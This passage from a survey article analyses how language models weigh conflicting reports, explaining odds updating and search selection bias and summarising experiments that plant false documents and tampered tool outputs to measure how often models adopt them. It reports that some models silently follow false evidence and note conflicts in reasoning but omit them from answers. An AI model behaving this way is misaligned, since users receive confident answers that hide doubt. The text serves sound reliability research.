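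The name on a report can also be wrong, since anyone can put a council's name on a web page. Suppose one page in five bearing the council's name is a forgery, and forgers always announce a closure. A page bearing the council's name then reads "closed" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 when the bridge is closed, and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28 when it is open. The ratio falls from 9 to about 3.3, too low to outweigh the other two reports, and the probability of "open" becomes 0.52. Attributing the text to "a page bearing the council's name" avoids a false premise, but someone still has to estimate how often such pages are genuine.

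The most serious objection is that nobody knows the likelihoods. The figures 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 are made up, and a system that invents such figures produces a precise answer without evidence for it. Estimating the likelihoods is itself a large problem.

Even a good record of past accuracy may not give the right likelihood ratio. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If nine days in ten are calm, the gauge is right 90% of the time. But it shows the same thing on windy days, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its reading gives no evidence about the wind. Friedl and colleagues point out that a capable system that knew of the fault would rely on its prior and its other measurements instead. A route planner that returns "open" for every road it has no news about behaves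 much like the jammed gauge. If the planner's likelihood ratio is set to 1 in the three-source example, the probability of "open" is 0.14.

There is a partial reply for a single report. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, uses the example of a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. Someone who has to bet on the next toss can only use the average over the possible biases, and so bets as if the coin were fair. By the same reasoning, if the planner's reliability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, its first report deserves the same weight as one from a planner known to be right 70% of the time. The reply doesn't extend to several reports from one source, because they all depend on the same unknown reliability. It also assumes that the system can assign a probability to each possible reliability.

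Independence is the easiest premise to violate without noticing. If the company wrote its system prompt after checking the route planner, the two "open" reports count as one, so the prompt's ratio should be 1 and the probability of "open" is 0.21 instead of 0.28. Goldszmidt and Pearl stress that someone must build independence into the model as an assumption. The reports can't establish it, however many there are.

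### How a report came to be seen

A system can get a report's wording and source right, judge the reliability and independence of its sources correctly, and still reach the wrong probability because it ignores why this report appeared and others didn't. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) analyse the general problem and observe that being told something may carry more information than the fact that it is true.

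One of their examples is the puzzle of three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner a puts his chance of execution at 2/3. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. If a conditions on "b will be executed", his chance of execution falls to 1/2. It would also have fallen to 1/2 if the jailer had named c, so a could have lowered it without asking, which is absurd.

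The mistake is to condition on the content of the answer and ignore how the jailer chose it. If c is to be spared, the jailer has to name b. If a is to be spared, he can name either b or c, and suppose he picks at random. The case where a is spared and the jailer names b has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the case where c is spared has probability 1/3. Prisoner a's chance of being spared is therefore still 1/3. This probability can change if the jailer chooses differently. If he never names c when he can avoid it, then a can conclude from hearing "c" that b will be spared and a will die.

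Grünwald and Halpern call the set of possible facts the naive space. The sophisticated space also includes what the informant would say in each case. Conditioning in the naive space gives the right answer only under a condition that statisticians call *coarsening at random*, which requires the chance of receiving a given observation to be the same in every situation in which it would be true. The jailer always names b when c is to be spared, so the condition requires him to always name b when a is to be spared too. But then he would name c when b is to be spared and never when a is, which violates the condition for the answer c, so no way of choosing satisfies it for both answers.

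Search creates the same problem. Suppose two sources cover the bridge, each with a reliability of 0.8 and independent errors, and the prior is even. The assistant searches for closures and sees one "closed" page, which the search shows if either source has published one. A system that uses only the source's reliability applies a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and gives "closed" a probability of 0.80.

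The event it should condition on is that the search showed a "closed" page. If the bridge is closed, this happens unless both sources are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the bridge is open, it happens unless both are right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(1 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.96 / 0.36 ≈ 2.67

and the probability of "closed" is 0.73. Everything the first calculation used was true. The page exists, the source wrote it, and the source is right 80% of the time.

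The error grows with the number of sources the search can use. With five such sources, the ratio is about 1.49 and the probability of "closed" is 0.60. With ten, the ratio is 1.12 and the probability is 0.53, because at least one of the ten is very often wrong. In the two-source case, finding no "closed" page also counts as evidence, because it means both sources reported "open". This lowers the probability of "closed" to 0.06, but a system that considers only the text in its context would leave it at 0.50.

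Even when we know which source wrote the page, the ratio depends on how the search breaks ties. Suppose the search returns source A's page whenever A and B have both reported "closed". Seeing A's page then tells us only that A reported "closed", so the ratio is 4. Seeing B's page tells us that B reported "closed" and A reported "open", and since the two are equally reliable, the ratio is 1. If the search instead breaks ties at random, the ratio is 2.67 for either page. No tie-breaking rule makes 4 correct for both pages, for the same reason that no jailer can satisfy the condition for both names.

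This simplifies how a search engine works, since it ranks pages by how well they match a query, not by the answer they give. But a query such as "bridge closed to lorries" matches closure notices best, and councils seldom publish a page to announce that a bridge is open. Agents also write their own queries and decide when to stop, so an agent that searches until it finds a closure will be in the ten-source case with no record of the nine pages it passed over.

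One remedy is to choose the sources in advance. Grünwald and Halpern prove that coarsening at random is guaranteed only when no two possible observations could be true together. If the assistant always looks up source A and records whatever it finds, the possible observations are "A reported closed" and "A reported open", which cannot both be true. The ratio of 4 is then correct.

Another approach is to model the selection. Bengio and colleagues pair each observation with a variable recording which statement was selected, and condition on both the statement and its selection. This conditions on the right event, but someone still has to supply the selection probabilities, which commercial search engines don't publish. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberately selected data from their analysis.

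A system that doesn't know the selection process can still calculate how much that process could matter. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) develops update rules for such cases. In the two-source example, when the assistant sees A's page, the ratio is between 1 and 4, depending on how the search breaks ties, so the probability of "closed" is between 0.50 and 0.80. The assistant could tell the driver that one source reports a closure and that the search may have missed others reporting that the bridge is open.

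## What models believe when texts disagree

The odds rule gives the probability that a system should reach from a set of reports. To find out what language models do in practice, researchers put a contradiction in the context and record the model's answer, or the probability it assigns to each possible answer, as a working measure of what it believes. When the planted text is false, they usually report the *adoption rate*, which is how often a model that has seen the false value repeats it in its final answer.

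### Memory against a document

Early experiments suggested that large models tend to stick to what they learned in training when a passage contradicts it. Longpre and colleagues, for instance, found that their biggest models were the most likely to keep the original answer after a substitute had replaced it throughout the passage. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the substitution method contributed to this result. Changing one name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer, as in their example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Given only this sentence as evidence and asked to name the US capital, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C.

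Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write the opposing evidence from scratch. They first asked eight models questions without documents and had each model write out the background to its answers. For each answer, they then chose a rival answer for ChatGPT to support in a passage. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, which suggested that its memory was unsettled. Finally, each model chose between its original answer, the rival and "uncertain".

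With these passages, the models rarely kept their original answers from memory. The memorization ratio measures how often a model gave its original answer, counting only responses that matched either the original or the rival answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities in the Wikidata database, the ratio was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 3.7% for ChatGPT when two passages supported the rival answer and none supported the original.

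The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A fluent, detailed passage is the kind of text someone would write if the claim were true, while the sentence about London looks like an editing mistake. The fluent passage therefore has the higher likelihood ratio, and a careful reader would also give it more weight. Following it was sometimes correct, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory. In one case, the model misremembered who produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the rival passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

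How experimenters write the evidence still makes a difference. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions it had answered from memory in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. The model gave the document's answer on 64% of 113 questions when the researchers had minimally edited a passage, and on 94% of 779 questions taken from Xie and colleagues' work. The questions also differ, so the writing may not explain the whole gap.

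Xie and colleagues also gave models passages on both sides. These are the memorization ratios on PopQA:

| Passages for memory | Passages for the rival | ChatGPT (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

They describe GPT-4's preference for its original answer, when it sees one passage on each side, as confirmation bias, which may be unfair. Under the odds rule, two equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out and leave the prior, so a model that was confident beforehand should keep its answer. The rule doesn't explain why the ratio rises when the balance goes from one against one to two against two, although some of the added passages came from Wikipedia and may have been more convincing. It also doesn't explain the effect of order. Llama 2 7B kept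 its original answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when the rival passage did, while order hardly affected GPT-4.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied the size of the error in the document. They wrote over 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, paired each with a document containing the answer, and then altered the documents. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10. They gave names a slight, a significant and a comical variant, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. They also kept the cases in which the document was right and the model's memory wrong, because otherwise a model could earn a perfect score by ignoring every document.

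| | Only the document is right: followed it (%) | Only memory is right: followed the document (%) | Only memory is right: kept memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 31.3 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 40.1 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0 | 49.0 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 60.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 62.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3 | 79.3 | 52.9 | 20.8 |

Models adopted a false value from a retrieved text less often when it was further from the truth and when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. In the steepest case, a 10-point rise in that probability was associated with a 4.5-point fall in adoption. Both tendencies are sensible, but models can still accept small errors. A model is more likely to accept a dose that is 20% too high than one that is ten times too high, and the smaller error can still harm a patient.

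Wu and colleagues based a correction method on the second tendency. The system answers once with the document and once without, and keeps whichever answer has the higher average token probability. This raised accuracy for all three models they tried, though the models also kept more of their own wrong answers.

Newer models still follow plausible false documents. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They selected 86 of 150 professional-level questions in psychology, economics and health, keeping those that had a plausible wrong answer and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time unaided. A model then wrote a document supporting the wrong answer to each question. The five models mostly chose the document's answer, both on these questions and on Xie and colleagues' questions. They did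 not do so on FaithEval, an older benchmark whose false evidence contradicts common sense. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from memory more often than the other models.

Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. The psychology documents misled models the most, and models mentioned those conflicts the least. Luo and colleagues distinguish *silent adoption*, in which the model follows the document without mentioning the conflict, from *flagged adoption*, in which it points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. All five models were more likely to keep the right answer when they flagged the conflict, but this doesn't show that flagging helps, since an implausible document would make models more likely to do both. Models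 may also have followed some documents because they treated the task as reading comprehension.

### Two documents with named sources

When a model's memory is one side of the conflict, it is hard to tell how much a document's named source matters. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ruled out memory by asking about 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. They presented the facts in tables so that writing style could not influence the result, and changed one attribute at a time, such as a person's nationality or a company's headquarters. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The two tables in a pair differ in one value, and both versions are equally plausible.

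They then attributed the tables to invented sources of four types: a government agency such as a civil registry, a local newspaper, a private individual, or a social media account with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. They ran 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each model had to choose between answers A and B, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the two letters instead of having the model write a reply. Their measure of source preference is

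SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | the same tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives the value in table A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. The probability rises to 0.80 when table A is attributed to a government agency and table B to a social media user. The source preference is the difference, 0.25 towards the government agency. Subtracting the first probability removes any bias towards the value itself. Schuster and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results to balance any position bias.

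All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. The overall ranking put government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and no model had circular preferences. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender had little effect.

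Asking a model which source is more credible is an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction.

### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues next set one government table against a social media value that appeared more than once. The shift in this table is how much source preference changed from the case with one table on each side, averaged over the models.

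| Social media side | Sources for the value | Times the table appears | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| One table naming both users | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

All the models switched to the social media value whenever the table appeared twice, but they kept the government's value when both users' names appeared above a single table. Two separate tables and one merged table both show that two users gave this value. Showing one user's table twice adds no evidence, but it moved the models almost as far as a real majority did. The models were mostly responding to how many times the value appeared in the context.

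This casts some doubt on Xie and colleagues' finding that models side with the majority of passages. Their passages were worded differently, but each added passage also repeated the answer, so their experiment can't separate the effect of more sources from the effect of more mentions.

Instructions helped only a little. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility, and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The models' preferences moved back towards government sources, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

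Fine-tuning worked better. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that they trained to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term keeps the student's answers close to the original model's on ordinary pairs. The second trains the student to answer a pair with a repeated table as the teacher answers the same pair without the repeat. The training examples used newspapers and individuals, and the test used government agencies, social media users and new entities.

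The researchers combined the trained student with a prompt about credibility. When a government table contradicted a table with no source, repetition shifted the original model by 45.9 points and the prompted student by 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The student kept 72.5% of the original model's preference for the government table. When the opposing table came from social media users, the reduction was 78.3%. These figures are for one small model, and the method preserves the teacher's ranking of sources even if that ranking is poor.

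The study's main limit is that it forces models to choose between two answers. If two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source, a sensible reader would decline to choose. Schuster and colleagues therefore ran a version with a third option, "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10% when there were no sources, and only one went above 50%. Eleven still produced the same ranking, so the ranking is not just a product of the forced choice. But the models answered immediately, and a model that reasons at length before writing a full reply could behave differently. The experiment is also entirely in English, with American-style names and newspapers.

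In such a simple setting, software could delete the duplicate table before the model reads it. Schuster and colleagues point out that real search results are harder to clean up this way.

### Instructions to ignore a source

A model may rank a newspaper above a forum post and still believe the forum post when that is its only source. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) checked this in *The SMeL Test* with documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. In one story, a woman worried about her son's care recalls that a disability institute has a budget of $9.5 billion, while the encyclopedia article puts it at $11 billion.

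The test has three tasks. In the first, the model receives one untrustworthy document among 15 irrelevant ones, and has to answer "I don't know" instead of repeating the document's figure. In the second, it receives a reliable and an unreliable document that disagree, and has to give the reliable one's answer. In the third, it has to summarise the topic without using anything that only the unreliable document contains. In every task the prompt warns the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. These are the failure rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was *Britannica*:

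| Task | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | o4-mini (%) | o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the only relevant source | 99.8 | 71.3 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Choose between two sources | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Write a summary from two sources | 29.5 | 6.7 | 33.5 | 48.7 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always disregarded the story's figure when *Britannica* gave a different one, but almost always repeated it when there was no alternative. It could evidently tell the two kinds of source apart. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models can make this judgement but have trouble acting on it. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

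Some of the failures are less serious than the label suggests. The task with two sources counts "I don't know" as a failure. On pairs of real news articles with invented details added, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time, including the 22% of the time it answered "I don't know". The task with one source counts only abstention as success, so an answer such as "a piece of fan fiction gives $9.5 billion" gets no credit. These models also date from 2025 or earlier. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that newer models still trust documents readily, but Luo and colleagues did not tell their models to ignore anything.

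### Shifting the balance inside the model

Developers can also change how much a model relies on its documents without changing the documents or the instructions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding*. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Context-aware decoding calculates the scores with the document and again without it, then exaggerates the difference:

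softmax[(1 + α) × logit(y | c, x) − α × logit(y | x)]

Here y is a possible next token, c is the document, and x is the question plus any text already written. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at α = 0 the model behaves as usual. Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for knowledge conflicts.

In their example, the LLaMA model recalls that Argentina has won two World Cups, and the document lists wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. The model still answers "Two". Suppose, to make the arithmetic simple, that "Two" and "Three" are the only possible tokens:

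| | "Two" | "Three" | Odds on "Three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1/9 |
| Question and document | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2/3 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 |

Reading the document multiplied the odds on "Three" by 6, from 1/9 to 2/3. Setting α to 1 multiplies them by 6 again, which under the odds rule amounts to counting the same document twice. That is a reasonable correction for a model that gives documents too little weight, but the method would make the same adjustment if the document were wrong.

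With the method, LLaMA 30B gave the substituted name in 37.7% of its answers on Longpre and colleagues' altered passages, up from 9.6%. Its accuracy on the unaltered passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained on those questions, lost three points on the unaltered passages. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to prevent this kind of adjustment from making answers worse.

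Context-aware decoding applies the same α to every document. Ye and colleagues try to adapt to each case with a system called Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR). It computes three numbers: how closely the document matches the topic of the question, how factually consistent the two are, and how well the model could answer from memory alone. A document that is on topic but factually inconsistent signals a conflict. A small added network turns the three numbers into extra input for the model. With TCR, a Llama 3 8B system had an F1 score of 84.3 out of 100 for detecting conflicts, compared with 71.2 for prompting alone. F1 accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms.

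In tests by Ye and colleagues, models switched from their own answer to the document's about 42% of the time when the memory score was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. They suggest trusting memory when the score is above 0.7 and otherwise examining the document. This rule is risky for facts that change, because a model's confidence is not evidence that a fact is still current. For example, a model can be very confident about an outdated number of World Cup wins.

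It's also unclear how well TCR resists misleading documents. The abstract reports that misleading documents overrode correct memory 29.3 points less often. The results table labels this measure "lower is better", but shows it rising from 19.5 to 61.9 with Llama 3 8B on one of the two question sets. The label may be reversed, since the paper's text describes a drop in the measure as harmful. Even then, the change would be 42.4 points rather than the 29.3 in the abstract.

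*Steering* intervenes earlier in the calculation. As a model processes text, each layer reads from and adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, recorded these numbers for plain questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and for the same questions after a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Lyon". They averaged each group at one layer and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction v. While the model answered a new question, they replaced its numbers h with h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards its memory, and a negative α pushes it towards the document.

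On the altered passages, a positive α raised the share of memory answers from 33.7% to 56.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B. A negative α raised the share of document answers from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama and from 52.6% to 65.4% for Gemma. The direction Lou and colleagues found on one dataset also worked on others, though unevenly. It raised Llama's memory answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on one dataset, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. On conflict-free questions that the models had answered perfectly, steering towards memory lowered accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset. The technique requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide.

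Researchers also try to find out which source an answer relied on. If a model answers "Paris" and the document also gives Paris, the answer alone can't show whether the model used the document or its memory. Yu and colleagues replace the document with one that names Rome, which shows whether the model follows a changed document but not where the original "Paris" came from.

They also found that the best internal signal for predicting a model's choice differed from the best one for changing it. With Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how far the model's internal numbers moved when a conflicting passage replaced an agreeing one. The size of the movement predicted the model's answer with a score of 0.960, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Movement along one direction scored only 0.593. But pushing the model along that direction changed 24 of 110 answers from the one the model had memorized to the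 one in the document, while an equally strong push based on size alone changed none. Being able to predict which input a model will follow therefore doesn't by itself give a developer a way to change its choice.

Context also affects a model's internal signals of truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had models write one text supporting a statement and another refuting it, so that one was true and the other false. They measured the difference between the model's internal activations just before it began each text. Adding a document to the context changed the direction of this difference, and documents that contradicted the model's memory changed it more than documents that agreed with it. A signal calibrated without documents may therefore be unreliable for checking a document the model has just read.

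### From what models favour to what they should favour

It is easy to infer from many of these studies that a model should favour the input it does favour. Schuster and colleagues avoid this inference, describing their ranking as descriptive and writing that no perfect ranking exists for every context. Their experiment could not have shown which input a model should favour, because the entities are fictional and neither table is true.

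*ClashEval* does have true answers, so we can use its figures to test the step. Suppose a system's documents sometimes contradict the model's memory, and exactly one of the two is right each time. Let w be the share of these conflicts in which the document is wrong. From the figures above, GPT-4o would be right with probability 0.903 × (1 − w) + 0.327 × w. A program that always copied the document would be right with probability 1 − w.

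| Documents wrong in | Always copy (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of conflicts | 90.0 | 84.5 | 86.9 |
| 50% of conflicts | 50.0 | 61.5 | 74.3 |

Always copying the document is more accurate than GPT-4o when documents are wrong in fewer than about 23% of conflicts, and more accurate than Claude Opus below about 14%. Even Opus may therefore reject too many correct entries from a pharmacy database that staff check every week, while GPT-4o may accept far too many errors from the open web. The best policy can change with the source's error rate even if the model's preference stays the same. The calculation assumes that errors in real documents are as easy to spot as those in *ClashEval*, but nobody knows whether they are.

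A benchmark's scoring can also determine which source counts as correct. One of Lou and colleagues' test sets supplies counterfactual documents and gives the model credit for using them. Steering Llama towards the document raised its score from 62% to 82%. That change would improve a system meant to follow an updated company manual, but it would make a system meant to report the truth repeat more false statements.

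The models' ranking of sources may well match average accuracy, because models learned their preferences from human writing and people have some reason to trust a civil registry over an anonymous account. The ranking could serve as a starting guess when nothing else is known, but it can mislead in a particular case. A council page that nobody has updated for a month is worse evidence about whether a bridge is open than a post from a lorry driver waiting at the barrier. The models' preferences also do not follow accuracy closely. Showing the same table twice was enough to reverse the ranking, and an older model changed its answer when the same two passages swapped places.

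Knowing what a model favours helps developers predict its mistakes. They can remove duplicate documents if repetition sways the model, and withhold low-quality sources if it repeats whatever a lone source says. Steering and context-aware decoding let developers increase or decrease how much the model relies on documents. To choose the setting, developers need to estimate how often the documents are wrong when they contradict the model, which neither method does for them.

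## Wrong results from tools

A tool result exists because the system asked for it, and the request partly determines what comes back, whereas people usually write documents for other readers before anyone asks the question. A tool result often has no visible author. Computations, database records, summaries of search results and another model's account of a document can all appear in the same part of the context. Instructions can appear there too, and how much authority they have is a separate question.

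### Observation or report

A model can treat a tool's output as possibly wrong, as it can any other text. The message formats described earlier don't require it to accept the output as it is. Cheng and colleagues, however, treat tool output as authoritative. They hold that a model can weigh retrieved documents against one another but has to accept what a tool returns.

Strictly speaking, every tool result is a report, because the system can be sure only that a program returned certain characters. Treating a result as an *observation* means taking its content as given, without applying a likelihood ratio. This shortcut is reasonable when a false result is so improbable that allowing for it would hardly change the answer. The results of ordinary computer arithmetic can be treated this way, but only as answers to the exact calculation the system entered.

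Suppose a bridge has a weight limit of 18 tonnes. A lorry weighs 8 tonnes empty and carries 24 pallets of 450 kilograms each, so it weighs 18.8 tonnes and should not cross. An agent misreads 24 as 20 on the cargo list, uses a calculator to work out 8,000 + 20 × 450, and gets 17,000 kilograms. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is only as reliable as the agent's reading of the list. If the agent misreads one list in 50, it will get the wrong weight about one time in 50, even with a perfect calculator.

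| Tool | What the system can usually take as observed | What remains a report |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The answer to the sum entered | That the sum describes the lorry |
| Database lookup | What the record contained at that moment | That the record is correct and current |
| Search summary | The text the search service returned | What the pages contain, and whether it is true |
| Another model | The account the model returned | What the document contains, and whether it is true |

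*From Proof to Program* (2025) compared models' solutions to math problems with and without a tool that runs code. With the tool, models made fewer arithmetic errors but more logical errors and unjustified assumptions, and fewer of their solutions were free of errors. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash took a tool's approval of some records to mean that they were spatially plausible, which the tool does not check.

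A program that returns a prediction can look just like one that returns a calculation. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small Qwen 2.5 models a program trained to guess an academic paper's subject from its citation links. The guesses were right between 30% and 71% of the time, depending on how many of the linked papers shared the paper's subject. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the same answer as the program at least 97.6% of the time. The agent could make up to six calls, and the program could also return a score that flagged its likely errors, but in 83% of cases the agent made one call, read the label and stopped. Wang and Vemuri had told the agents to consult their tools, which explains why they made the call but not why they treated a fairly unreliable prediction as an observation.

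### Which is wrong when tool and memory disagree

To decide how far to trust a tool, a developer needs to know how often it is wrong when it contradicts the model. Cheng and colleagues' data give a rough answer, and nobody planted the errors. They put questions from mathematics, science and general knowledge tests to seven models twice, once telling them to use only memory and once only tools. These are the results for four of the models, as percentages of all questions:

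| | The two answers conflict | Only the tool-based answer is right | Only the memory answer is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |

The tool-based answer was right in 51% of GPT-4o's conflicts, 31% of Qwen's and 7% of QwQ's. A calculator is equally accurate whichever model uses it, but the model can still get a wrong result from it. Cheng and colleagues list outdated or incorrect tool data among the causes of conflict, along with models choosing the wrong tool, passing it the wrong arguments or misreading its output. What matters is therefore how reliable the model and tool are together, which a developer can't look up in the tool's documentation.

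Cheng and colleagues then showed each model both of its answers and asked it to settle the conflict. When only one answer was right, GPT-4o ended up wrong about 42% of the time, regardless of which answer was right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Warning GPT-4o about misinformation cut its rate of conflict only from 14.1% to 13.8%. Adding retrieved documents cut it to 11.5%, although two answers can agree and both be wrong.

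Other studies confirm that models both accept wrong tool outputs and reject correct ones. In *ToolGate* (2026), a wrong tool output overturned an agent's correct reading of an image in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) tested four models on four sets of mathematical problems. In every combination of model and problem set, at least 15% of errors came from the model rejecting a correct tool output in favour of its own faulty reasoning.

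### Planting errors in three tools

The largest study of the subject measures only the first mistake, trusting a tool that is wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran 14 models with three tools and altered what the tools returned. (This is a separate study from the one on inferential conflicts.)

For web search, the models wrote their own queries to answer 418 factual questions. Before they saw the results, another model rewrote them to support a fixed wrong answer and removed the right one. In the plausible version, the wrong answer was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the correct one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. Other versions used the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11", or an invented name, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

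The second tool was a *sub-agent*, a separate model that does a task and returns only its final report. Here it supplied five-sentence summaries of 45 papers and novels. The plausible errors replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, a summary of "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, described the design as using convolution instead of attention. Another version kept all the true claims and added a false one.

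The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues multiplied every number in a problem's output by the same factor, which they set separately for each problem. The milder version scaled the numbers up or down by a ratio between 1.01 and 2, and the severe version by a ratio of up to 101. Both versions also reversed the sign in half the problems.

Besides the adoption rate, Yang and colleagues report an *override rate*, which is the adoption rate on items that the model got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. These are averages over the 14 models:

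| | Search (%) | Sub-agent (%) | Code executor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7 | 28.8 | 85.3 |
| Adoption of plausible or milder errors | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
| Override by plausible or milder errors | 56.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
| Adoption of unrelated values, added claims or severe errors | 12.6 | 27.3 | 24.5 |

Models adopted the invented names and values 36.9% of the time. No model resisted errors from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of the milder code errors but 67.7% of the plausible search errors. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the search questions. These models adopted plausible errors 48.9% to 59.3% of the time, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%.

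Some of this adoption is sensible. A model whose training ended last year should rely on search results for the name of the current chancellor, and nothing in the altered results contradicted the false name. Adoption was highest, at 76.6%, for facts that change quickly. It is harder to defend for facts that never change, where the rate was still 53.9%. Before searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II afterwards.

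A model can reasonably accept a tool's result over its own calculation, even when the calculation is correct. Suppose a model's own arithmetic is right 90% of the time and a code executor fails once in 10,000 runs. When the two disagree, the odds that the executor is right are (0.9999 × 0.1) / (0.0001 × 0.9), or about 1,100 to 1. In the experiment, the executor was always wrong, and the models had no warning of this.

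The models did have ways to detect the errors, however. A wrong sign is often easy to spot, and models adopted 14.7% of the milder errors with a reversed sign, compared with 56.3% of those without. Because the fault applied the same factor to every number in the output, an agent could also have exposed it by having the program print the number 1. The models did better on easier calculations, adopting 13.0% of the milder errors in addition and 57.1% of those in logarithms.

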